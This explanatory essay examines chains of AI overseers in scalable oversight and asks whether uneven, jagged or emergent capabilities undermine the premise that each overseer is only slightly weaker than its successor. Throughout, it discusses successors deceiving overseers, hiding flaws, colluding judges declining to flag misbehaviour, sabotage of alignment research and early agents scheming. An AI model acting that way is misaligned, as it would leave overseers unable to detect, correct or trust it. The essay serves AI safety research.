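# Uneven Capability Gaps and the Premise That Each AI Overseer Is Only Slightly Weaker

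## The argument that each AI can oversee a slightly stronger one

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research on supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One of its most common plans is a chain of overseers, which some researchers call bootstrapping. People train and check a first AI until they can trust it. That AI trains and checks a somewhat more capable one, which does the same for a third, and so on, up to systems far beyond human ability. An overseer is any person, AI, or team of both that judges, trains or monitors another AI. The successor is the more capable AI that the overseer must check, and it may go on to oversee the next.

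The plan depends on the small-gap premise, which holds that each overseer in the chain is only slightly weaker than its successor. Critics object that AI abilities are uneven and sometimes appear abruptly. A successor could be close to its overseer on average but far ahead in deception, for example, or in a field of science that the overseer barely understands. A small average gap would then give little assurance that oversight will work.

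### Why people cannot do all the checking

A standard way to steer a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This works well as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, describes a case where it would break down, in which an assistant writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly.

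In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use the example of a human overseer who has to judge a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. They expect supervision to get harder as the gap between overseer and AI widens, especially when the AI works at machine speed and scale.

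Bad ratings do more damage than a missed inspection because the model learns from them. If reviewers approve code with a hidden flaw, training reinforces whatever produced the flaw. Ansh, a researcher, wrote on the forum LessWrong in December 2023 that machine learning relies heavily on a labeller more capable than the model learning from the labels. There may be exceptions, such as when a weaker labeller labels only the cases it is sure of.

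Scalable oversight tries to strengthen an overseer that would otherwise be weaker than the AI it supervises. Shah and colleagues describe a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that it achieves what the client wanted, but a second AI could point to a few suspect lines, which a person could judge quickly. In a more elaborate scheme called debate, two copies of an AI attack each other's answers for a human judge. Methods like these rely on checking work being easier than producing it. Ansh sets a demanding standard, that the strengthened overseer should be more capable than the AI it supervises and should remain so as that AI improves.

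That second requirement is what leads to a chain. If AI helpers do much of the overseer's work, then the overseer needs better helpers as the supervised AI improves, and an obvious source of them is the last AI that passed inspection. The mathematician I. J. Good observed in 1959 that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one. Good was writing about capability, and a chain of overseers runs the same loop for safety. (Paul Christiano's capability amplification, which builds a strong overseer out of many weaker helpers, is a close relative.)

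### Three links of a chain

Joshua Clymer, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a worked example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Will Plausibly Be Fine*. He published the post on LessWrong on 18 September 2025 under the account name joshc, which is listed as his on his profile page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

The post responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Clymer reads the book as arguing that developers can train an AI only on tasks they can grade and in settings where it cannot cause a disaster. Later the AI will be much more intelligent and will have options it never had in training, such as control of military technology, and nobody can infer from its earlier good behaviour what it will do with them. Clymer's answer is to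 make this change gradually.

People are the overseers at the first link. They train AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to do machine-learning research that would take a human expert about 12 months. Clymer picks this level because he thinks people could still reliably check that agents this capable follow instructions.

At the second link, the 12-month agents become the overseers. Developers ask them to create a system that will follow instructions on harder research tasks, the kind that take an expert 24 months. This works only if building the trustworthy 24-month agent is itself a job of no more than 12 months. Clymer sees several ways for the weaker agents to supervise the stronger one and describes two. In the first, many 12-month agents pool their efforts to score the work of a single 24-month agent. In the second, they collect hard forecasting questions from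 historical data and train the successor to answer without seeing the outcomes. The overseers could not have made the forecasts themselves, but they can compare a forecast with what happened. The second method works only where the right answer is on record, as it is for a past election but not for whether a proposed training method will make the next AI safer or help it escape control.

At the third link, the 24-month agents become the overseers and build an AI that people can trust outside machine learning, in work such as leadership and diplomacy. Building it must again be within the overseers' ability, as a 24-month research task. The previous step, from 12 to 24 months, was along a single scale, but this one moves from machine learning to other subjects, and Clymer offers no measure by which that change is small.

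He suggests that after many more rounds, the agents might keep democratic institutions in place even if they had absolute power, which the early agents would not do. Developers would never have had to build such an AI directly.

### Where the plan relies on a small gap

Clymer argues that each generation of AI faces the problem of "aligning a slightly more capable successor", where aligning an AI means getting it to pursue what its developers intend. "No system needs to align an AI system that is vastly smarter than itself," he writes. He concludes from this small gap that the problem does not obviously become much harder as capabilities improve.

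A reader of the post asked how people would oversee an AI that was doing alignment research, and how they would know whether its changes made things better or helped it evade oversight. In reply, joshc imagined superintelligences in 2035 building Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that enclose a star to capture its energy. In that scenario, a "slightly weaker superintelligence" would oversee the builders instead of people. Whether the builders are safe then depends on whether that overseer was aligned, which depends on whether its own, slightly weaker overseer was aligned, and so on back to an AI not much smarter than people.

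Clymer anticipates the objection that dividing one enormous change into many small ones only hides the difficulty. He replies that as AIs become more capable, their work becomes harder to evaluate, but they also put more labour into evaluating it. This is a fair answer to a worry about the quantity of checking, but it leaves open whether any amount of effort can make up for an ability that none of the overseers has.

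DeepMind's account is more guarded. Shah and colleagues expect automated researchers to surpass human ones before superintelligence arrives, if it ever does, so they make bootstrapping a key part of later safety work. They describe a process in which "AI systems are designed by earlier AI systems that have already been aligned", and the earlier systems align the new ones better than people would. They also propose a nearer-term version, in which developers use the previous generation of AI as the judge when they align a new one.

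Neither passage specifies how much stronger each AI is than the one before it, but the same paper addresses this elsewhere. Shah and colleagues think an overseer has enough advantages to manage an AI with "moderately stronger" capabilities or concepts, even if the same methods would fail against a superintelligence. They also assume that general capabilities will not jump while computing power and research effort grow gradually. Together, these claims amount to a looser form of Clymer's premise, because if an overseer can manage only a moderately stronger AI, the chain works only if each AI is at most moderately stronger than the one before it.

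DeepMind also holds that only an aligned AI can serve as a link in the chain. Its strategy has two lines of defence: training a model to be aligned, and limiting the damage through monitoring and access controls if the training fails. Only the first supports bootstrapping, because an aligned model will, in DeepMind's phrase, "try its best" when it aligns the next one. Controls might stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but they don't ensure that it does good alignment work, and sabotage would be hard to spot in research that is new to everyone.

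Plans of this general kind are common. Michael Dickens (2025), in *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, calls them "alignment bootstrapping" and finds them in DeepMind's and Anthropic's strategies, as well as in individual plans by Clymer, Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. His definition is broader than a chain of overseers, since it covers any plan in which developers set an AI to work on alignment once it is good enough to do AI research but not yet an existential threat. If that AI found a method that worked at every level of capability, the size of later steps would not matter. The plan depends on the small-gap premise when the AI finds no such method and each generation has to solve the problem again for the next.

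### The argument as four premises

Stripped of examples, the argument runs:

1. The first AI in the chain is trustworthy.
2. Each successor is only slightly more capable than its overseer.
3. An overseer that is slightly weaker than its successor can check that successor well enough.
4. Success at each link carries along the chain: a successor that passes an adequate check is itself trustworthy and fit to oversee the next.

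Therefore every AI in the chain is trustworthy, including the last one, which no person could have checked. "Well enough" in premise 3 has to mean that the overseer would notice an untrustworthy successor in time to retrain or reject it. Premise 2 is the small-gap premise.

This argument has the same structure as a proof by mathematical induction. Induction proves a statement for every whole number from 1 upward in two parts. The base case shows that the statement holds for 1, and the induction step shows that if it holds for some number *n*, it also holds for *n* + 1. Let T(*n*) stand for "the *n*th AI in the chain is trustworthy". Premise 1 is the base case, T(1), and the other three premises give the induction step. If T(*n*) is true, the next AI is only slightly more capable (premise 2), so the *n*th AI can check it well enough (premise 3), and T(*n* + 1) follows (premise 4). Clymer's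 reply about Dyson spheres uses the same reasoning in reverse, starting from an AI far along the chain and working back to the base case.

A proof by induction needs its step to hold at every *n*, because a single failure can leave the conclusion unproven for every larger *n*. A well-known classroom fallacy "proves" that all horses are the same colour. One horse is trivially the same colour as itself. The inductive step assumes that any group of *n* horses shares a colour, and considers a group of *n* + 1. By that assumption, all the horses except the first share a colour, and so do all except the last. These two smaller groups overlap, so the whole group shares a colour. The step is valid for every *n* from 2 upward, but it fails in going from one horse to two, where the smaller groups have no horse in common. That one failure leaves the conclusion unproven for every group of two or more.

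A failure in a chain of AI overseers can corrupt every later check, whereas a failed induction step only leaves the later cases unproved. If the seventh AI wrongly passes an untrustworthy eighth, the eighth then trains and judges the ninth. Shah and colleagues discuss a related danger, collusion, in which a misaligned AI judge chooses not to flag bad behaviour by the AI it is judging. Every later check could then find no problems. The total risk can also be large even when each link is likely to hold. If each link holds with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, the chance that 34 in a row all hold is about one half.

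### Which premises the objection attacks

The objection from uneven abilities targets premises 2 and 3, so the clearest way to test it is to grant premises 1 and 4, although neither is secure. Yudkowsky and Soares reject premise 1. In a passage that Clymer quotes, they argue that a merely human-level AI could not solve the alignment problem, and that one clever enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust beforehand. Clymer replies that agents trustworthy on one-year research tasks would be enough to start the chain, though he concedes that early agents might scheme against their developers. Dickens similarly doubts that people who do not yet know how to align an AI can trust the alignment work of one smarter than they are. Premise 4 is doubtful because an AI that behaves well in one job may be a poor overseer of another AI in a different job. But if the chain can break even when the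 first AI is honest and trustworthiness passes down the chain without loss, better training of the first AI will not fix the problem.

The argument is ambiguous because "slightly more capable" can refer to two different gaps between models. The general gap is the difference on an overall measure, such as an average score across many tests. The relevant gap is the difference in the abilities that determine whether oversight succeeds, such as the successor's skill at hiding a flaw compared with the overseer's skill at finding it.

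If premise 2 is about the general gap, it may well be true, because developers have some control over how large a step they take. But premise 3 then does not follow, because an overseer can be only slightly weaker on average and still be very bad at catching what its successor hides. Premise 3 looks much more plausible if premise 2 is about the relevant gap, but then premise 2 is the claim in dispute, and a small difference in overall scores does not establish it. The argument needs a single meaning of "slightly" that makes both premises true at every link. Clymer's figures of 12 and 24 months do not provide one, because they measure the length of the jobs each agent can finish, not how well the stronger agent could mislead the weaker ones that grade it.

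## What "slightly weaker" means when abilities are uneven

A new model can be much better than the last one at mathematics and hardly better at law. A capability profile records such differences by listing a model's level on each of many abilities separately. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), for example, proposes scoring AI systems on ten cognitive faculties, including reasoning and attention, and setting each score beside those of a sample of people. Anyone who calls an overseer "slightly weaker" than its successor is comparing two profiles, and the comparison can mean three things:

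- The general gap is small: the two models have similar overall scores.
- The gap is small on every single ability.
- The relevant gap is small: the models are close on the abilities that decide whether oversight works.

A small general gap does not guarantee that either of the others is small. Suppose that ten abilities count equally, and that the successor leads by 1 point on nine of them and by 31 points on the tenth. Its average lead is (9 × 1 + 31) / 10 = 4 points, the same as if it led by 4 points on everything. The more abilities the average covers, the less a single large lead raises it. On a test of a hundred abilities, 50 extra points on one of them raise the average by only half a point, even if that ability is writing code with flaws that reviewers miss.

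A small gap on every ability rules this case out and makes the average gap small too. It does not guarantee that the relevant gap is small, because oversight can set one of the successor's abilities against a different ability of the overseer. For example, an overseer might score 78 at deceiving and 40 at detecting, and its successor 80 and 42, on a scale where equal scores in deceiving and detecting mean an even contest. The two systems differ by only 2 points on each ability, but the overseer has to use its 40 at detecting against the successor's 80 at deceiving. It could not catch even a copy of itself, because the copy would score 78 at deceiving.

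Safety also doesn't require a small gap on every ability. Shah and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, has an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's, yet biologists can check its predictions against shapes measured in a laboratory. The premise that each overseer is only slightly weaker therefore needs to hold just for the abilities relevant to the particular job. An overseer with a laboratory can check a predicted protein shape without much insight into proteins, but it could hardly judge a ten-year research plan in biology that way.

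DeepMind's assumption that general capabilities will not jump does not solve this problem, because it limits only the gap in general capabilities, and any single ability could still jump.

### A scale without a natural unit

Even the general gap is hard to call small, because AI capability has no natural unit. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* reviews the usual measures. On a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, a small rise in score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Elo ratings, which come from chess, translate into the chance that one player beats another, but equal steps in Elo are not equal steps in skill. The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, resembles IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from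 85 to 100.

Epoch AI fixed its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. A developer could promise that no successor will be more than 5 points ahead of its overseer, a quarter of the distance between those two models. But the index gives no way to convert a 5-point lead into the probability that the successor fools its overseer. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its domain. Such a model could surprise an overseer.

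The total also depends on how the abilities are averaged. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored models on ten abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence and gave GPT-5 a total of 57%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) averaged the same ten scores differently and got about 24%. The second total is lower because its method lets strengths make up for less of the weaknesses, not because either total is a mistake. For an overseer, strengths may not make up for weaknesses at all, since being brilliant at mathematics does not help it notice a lie about a business deal.

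The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, adds that an aggregate score depends on an arbitrary mix of questions, and that relying on it means assuming later use will resemble the test. Few tests resemble the job of checking a more capable AI.

### Models that nobody can rank

Like "slightly", "weaker" is unclear when abilities are uneven, because which model is weaker can depend on how much each ability counts. If one model is at least as good as another at everything and better at something, it dominates the other, and everyone can agree that it is stronger, whatever they care about. But neither model dominates if one scores 70 in mathematics and 50 in law and the other scores 60 and 65. The second model has the higher average, 62.5 to 60, if the subjects count equally, but the first is ahead by 65 to 61.25 if mathematics counts three times as much as law.

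Mathematicians call an ordering of this kind a partial order. Some pairs of items in a partial order can't be ranked, whereas in a total order, such as the order of whole numbers, one of any two different items is always higher. An overall score turns the partial order of profiles into a total order by weighting each ability, but different weights can reverse the ranking.

The argument for the chain assumes that models can be ranked, with each AI slightly more capable than the one before it. If a successor and its overseer can't be ranked this way, the overseer is ahead on some abilities and behind on others. This isn't necessarily a problem, since a developer might deliberately pick an overseer that is worse overall but better at spotting deception. But an overseer that is "slightly weaker overall" could be ahead, slightly behind or far behind on the abilities that matter for oversight.

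### Jagged profiles

Researchers call an uneven profile jagged, particularly when a model succeeds at one task and fails at another that looks much the same. An early source of the word is a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants. According to Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this a "jagged technological frontier". Gans credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

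The pattern has persisted in more capable models. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which includes figures on how AI agents do in its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A company might group all of this work together as "AI research".

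Gans, an economist, treats jaggedness as a problem of missing information. Users often know a model's average quality but can't see how reliable it is on the task in front of them. In his mathematical model, all possible tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the right answer at scattered points. Between two known points *a* and *b* it has to interpolate, while the true answer wanders at random. Its expected squared error at a task *x* is then

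(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*).

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the length of the gap.

Gans illustrates the consequences with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The short spans are stiff, but the long ones sag dangerously. The average span is 5 metres, but somebody walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The effect is stronger if the known points fall at random along the line, because a random task then lands in a gap that is, on average, twice as long as the average gap. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the whole bridge safer, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans. This is why, on Gans's account, headline scores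 can keep rising while surprising failures persist.

An overseer that trusted its own average accuracy would make the walker's mistake. If it knew its weak spots, it could refuse to judge those cases or hand them to someone else. Gans shows that a user who knows an AI's weak spots benefits even from an AI too risky to use without that knowledge. He also finds that users learn these weak spots slowly when tasks vary in many ways at once.

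Gans assumes that knowledge has gaps and works out what follows. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) studied how such gaps might arise by training small neural networks to make predictions in an artificial game. Each board in the game contains items that add up to five separate totals. The right prediction depends on only one of these totals and on a hidden switch that earlier boards turn on or off. After training, a simple classifier could read the useful total from the networks' internal states correctly 97–98% of the time, but the other totals only 5–10% of the time. The networks had learned the part of the arithmetic that the task needed and little of the rest.

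The networks' mistakes were also hard to see in ordinary games, where their average error was close to zero. On specially built sequences of boards, their predicted probabilities were off by about 0.25 in the worst cases, as large an error as if the network had the hidden switch in the wrong position. These were tiny networks in a made-up game, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way. If they do, the gaps in a model's abilities depend on what its training required, and a successor trained on different tasks would acquire skills its overseer never needed.

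### Uneven profiles and uneven gaps

Jaggedness alone does not support the objection to the chain. Two models with the same strengths and the same holes are both jagged, but the gap between them is even. Suppose that an overseer scores 90, 30 and 80 on three abilities, and compare two possible successors:

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | 90 | 30 | 80 | 66.7 |
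| Successor A | 93 | 33 | 83 | 69.7 |
| Successor B | 88 | 44 | 77 | 69.7 |

Successor A is as jagged as the overseer and scores 3 points higher on every ability. Successor B is less jagged than A and has the same average, but it is 14 points ahead of the overseer on the second ability. An overseer might therefore handle A but miss something that B does. The objection depends on uneven differences between the overseer and its successor, while a lot of writing on jagged AI covers only unevenness within a single model.

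*On Jaggedness* notes that people are also "jagged relative to each other". A hospital manager supervises surgeons without being able to operate. The essay warns that AI may be jagged in an alien way that human institutions were not built to handle. A manager has at least a rough idea of what surgeons know that managers do not, but the overseer of a new AI may lack even that.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a measure that fits the objection better than most. They define jaggedness by how much a model's gains differ between abilities over the course of training. If ability *i* gains *G*ᵢ, and the average gain over *m* abilities is *Ḡ*, their measure is

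*J* = (1/*m*) Σ (*G*ᵢ − *Ḡ*)².

This is the variance of the gains, and it works equally well for the differences between an overseer and a successor. For a model that improves by 4 points on everything, *J* is 0. In the example with nine gains of 1 and one of 31, *J* is 81, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 9 points around an average gain of 4. (Shu and Wei also argue that gains come out uneven because training has a limited budget of updates and spends it on whatever its objective rewards most. That part is theory without an experiment behind it.)

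Hendrycks and colleagues tested two models from one developer, so their scores allow the same calculation on real systems. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to the total:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
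| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 30 |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it dominates GPT-4 on this test. The average gain is 3 points, with a standard deviation of 2.6 and a range of 0 to 7. An overseer with GPT-4's profile would face a successor with the same long-term memory and far better reasoning. Some of the unevenness is an artefact of the 10-point maximum, since GPT-4 already had 8 points for general knowledge and could gain at most 2 more. The two models are also about two years apart, so the table cannot show how uneven a single small step would be.

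### Two strong models with different blind spots

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) compares models that were on the market at the same time in more detail. It contains 223 tasks from professional life, in areas such as acquisitions, pharmacy and fraud analysis. Each looks like a routine assignment but has a catch. In one, a company receives an offer to buy it, with a 48-hour deadline. Many models calculate what the company is worth but fail to recognize that a buyer in such a hurry probably thinks the price is low. Each task has up to five mandatory criteria, which an AI judge applies one at a time, and a model passes only if it meets all of them.

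Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61 tasks, the most of the 16 models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came second with 47. Both models passed 26 tasks, which is 31.7% of the 82 that at least one of them passed. That share would have been 77% (47/61) if Opus had passed every task that GPT-5.4 passed, but Opus failed 21 of them.

The mismatch is far from complete, though. If the two models' passes had been unrelated, they would have shared about 13 tasks. They shared twice that, so some tasks are easier for both. The KWBench results therefore fall between a strict ranking, in which each model can do everything the one below it can, and a set of models with nothing in common.

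The models were only 7 percentage points apart overall, but their results also differed by subject. Opus passed 50% of tasks about principal-agent problems, in which an adviser's interests conflict with those of the person taking the advice, while GPT-5.4 passed almost none. GPT-5.4 passed 67% of the consulting cases, where Opus scored near zero. These categories contain few tasks, so the percentages are rough. Even so, the principal-agent gap matters, because recognizing when an adviser has a reason to mislead is close to the core of an overseer's job.

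Maloo acknowledges that the low overlap could also come from noisy measurements of a single scale of ability. The pass rule makes the noise worse, because a model that has an 87% chance of meeting each of five criteria will pass the task only about half the time, and two runs of it would often disagree. Maloo ran each model three times and kept the run with the best total score, and a single AI model did all the judging. Comparing two runs of the same model would show how much disagreement comes from chance. The pattern by subject suggests that chance does not explain all of it.

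The bigger problem for the chain of overseers is that Opus and GPT-5.4 come from different companies, while a developer would probably use one of its own earlier models as the overseer. The eight models that Maloo compares pair by pair include two from Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed 35 tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash, which passed 30. No pair among the eight overlaps by more than 45%, so Pro and Flash can have passed at most 20 of the same tasks, and Pro must have failed at least 10 that Flash passed. If Pro had passed every task that Flash did, the overlap would have been 86%. This shows that models from one family can have different blind spots too, although Pro and Flash are different product lines and not an overseer and its replacement.

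Version updates are closer to a real succession. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines a negative flip as a question that the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. The average score can still rise if the new model fixes more answers than it breaks, but any real loss of ability means that the new model does not dominate the old one. Negative flips worry companies that rely on the old behaviour, but they are reassuring for oversight because they mark places where the older model does better. The danger for oversight comes from tasks that only the new model can do.

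Gains of that kind can be large from one generation to the next. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* lists 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The difference on these puzzles is hardly slight, even though the models are consecutive versions.

### The evidence for a common factor

However, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared model rankings across pairs of benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was nearly as high for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as for pairs within one category (0.79). If abilities were independent, these correlations would be near zero.

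Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the same pattern with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores that explains as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains as much of the rest as possible, and so on. The first component explained about half the variation. All the main benchmarks had positive and fairly similar weights in it, so it looks like general capability. Earlier research found much the same.

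The pattern also holds for newer models. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) compared two overall rankings of 603 model configurations, counting each effort setting of a model as a separate configuration, and found a rank correlation of 0.970.

This is the best evidence that small steps are safe. A model's abilities don't vary independently, and if one factor drives most of them, a successor that is slightly ahead overall will usually be slightly ahead on any particular ability.

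But correlations across a long list of models are weak evidence about neighbours on that list, such as an overseer and its successor. Height and vocabulary are closely correlated among children aged 4 to 16, because older children have more of both, but the correlation nearly vanishes among ten-year-olds. Epoch AI warns that, in its own figures, benchmarks covering models from many years will tend to show high correlations, because models far apart in time rank similarly on almost any test. The two rankings in *Balance of Benchmarks* agree almost perfectly over the whole list, yet one configuration of a model called Muse Spark 1.3 is eighth in one and thirteenth in the other.

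A calculation shows how much room is left. Measure everything in standard deviations across all models, and suppose that a model's score on one ability is

*x* = 0.9*g* + 0.44*e*,

where *g* is its general level and *e* is an independent quirk of that model on that ability. The general level then explains 81% of the variation in the ability, and the correlation of 0.9 is about what Epoch AI finds between its index and a typical benchmark. Now take a successor whose general level is only 0.1 standard deviations above its overseer's. The common factor puts it ahead by 0.09 on this ability. The two models' quirks produce a difference with a standard deviation of √2 × 0.44 ≈ 0.62, seven times as much. And with thirty abilities of this kind, the successor's largest lead would usually exceed a whole standard deviation. The common factor dominates the comparison between a 2023 model and a 2026 one,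 and the quirks dominate the comparison between neighbours.

This probably overstates the danger, because part of what looks like a quirk is random error in the test, and because models from one developer seem to share their quirks. In Epoch AI's analysis, a model scored higher on the second component if it did well at operating a computer or working as an agent, and lower if it did well at vision or very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness" and considers it borderline significant.

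If the pattern is real, Anthropic's models kept a similar profile through several releases. A successor from the same company would share many of its overseer's strengths and weaknesses, and the gap between them would be more even than the gap between Opus and GPT-5.4 on KWBench. On this point the evidence supports the case for building the chain. It is also a reason to keep training methods stable from one model to the next, because a new method could produce a successor with a different profile.

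### Abilities that nobody measures

The correlations between Epoch AI's index and the individual benchmarks that feed into it range from 0.46 to 0.96. So even among the abilities that researchers chose to measure, some follow the general trend much more loosely than others. The benchmarks mostly don't cover the abilities that determine whether oversight works. The twelve with the most weight in the general component test skills such as answering science questions, programming and competition mathematics, and none tests whether a model can deceive a checker or catch a deceiver.

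A test of how well a model detects lies is harder to make than a mathematics exam, which has an answer key. The difficulty of catching a lie depends on the liar, so the test needs someone or something to do the lying, and it goes out of date when a better liar arrives. Developers also have less reason to advertise a model's skill at deceiving people than its skill at programming.

Whether the general factor extends to these unmeasured abilities depends on why it exists, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once to satisfy customers. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. Epoch AI reads Claudiness as a little evidence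 for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agents that write software did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

The small-gap premise is much more plausible in the deep world, where a modest gap in general ability would imply a modest gap in deceiving and detecting, even if nobody measured those two abilities. In the contingent world, each ability depends on what training happens to improve. No developer sets out to teach a model to deceive its overseer, but training can reward deception by accident when a clever excuse earns a better rating than an honest failure. Detection would improve only if somebody worked on it.

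In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones, a division that directly affects overseers. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. A likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics.

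The evaluation nonprofit METR found a similar split in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of its tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An AI overseeing the next one in the chain has to do both kinds of work, designing good tests for it and judging arguments that have no answer key.

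So a developer could watch an overall score rise in small, steady steps while the models' ability to produce work grew faster than their ability to judge it. Each overseer would score only slightly below the model it oversees but be further behind at judging that model's work. The same unevenness might also protect the overseer, because planning a long deception is itself an open-ended task with no answer key to train against. If models are slow to improve at judging, they may be slow to improve at scheming too, and the overall score doesn't show which ability is growing faster.

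## Abilities that appear abruptly as models grow

Uneven progress is easier for an overseer to handle if every ability grows gradually. But some abilities seem to be missing from one model and fully present in a larger one. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody can predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

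On tests of these abilities, accuracy stays near the level of guessing as models grow, then climbs steeply. OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost nothing right on a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. Researchers have identified 137 abilities as emergent, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

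Developers can misjudge why a model lacks an ability. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. Google later scaled its PaLM model from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, and it scored well above chance without the changes that GPT-3's developers had suggested.

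One of the abilities that Wei and colleagues list is close to what an overseer does. Researchers had Anthropic models propose answers and then estimate the probability that each was right. This method of judging answers beat the standard one only in the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, so the ability to evaluate answers can also appear abruptly as models grow.

The premise that each overseer is only slightly weaker fails whenever an ability emerges at a size between the overseer's and its successor's. An overseer just below the threshold for arithmetic would have to check sums it could not do. If the new ability is deceiving reviewers, the overseer can't learn what to look for by studying its own behaviour.

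### Sudden compared with what?

An ability can appear suddenly relative to training inputs such as computing power and data, in calendar time, or from one model to the next. Only a jump between models directly affects the overseer, because each overseer oversees just one successor.

Abruptness in inputs such as training compute matters because it determines whether smaller steps between models would help the overseer. Suppose that success at some task rises steadily from 5% to 95% as compute grows tenfold. If a developer goes straight to ten times the compute, the overseer faces the whole 90-point rise at once, even though the curve is smooth. Five successive models, each with about 1.6 times the compute of the last, would divide it into rises of 18 points. But if success jumps from 5% to 95% at one exact level of compute, some model in the chain has to cross that level, and its overseer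 faces the full jump however small the steps are.

If AI systems accelerate AI research, a year's worth of models might arrive in a month. Each model could still be as close in capability to its overseer as before, but people would have less time to react when something went wrong.

### The measurement objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that emergence comes mostly from the way researchers keep score. Imagine a task with 30 steps, all of which have to be right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*³⁰:

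| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all 30 steps right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 98% | 55% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.7% | 91% |

When accuracy per step rises from 90% to 98%, the rate of full success rises from about 4% to about 55%. A plot of full success alone shows a model that can hardly do the task followed by one that succeeds more often than not, even if the underlying skill improved smoothly. Small tests add to the illusion. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions and look as if it lacks the ability.

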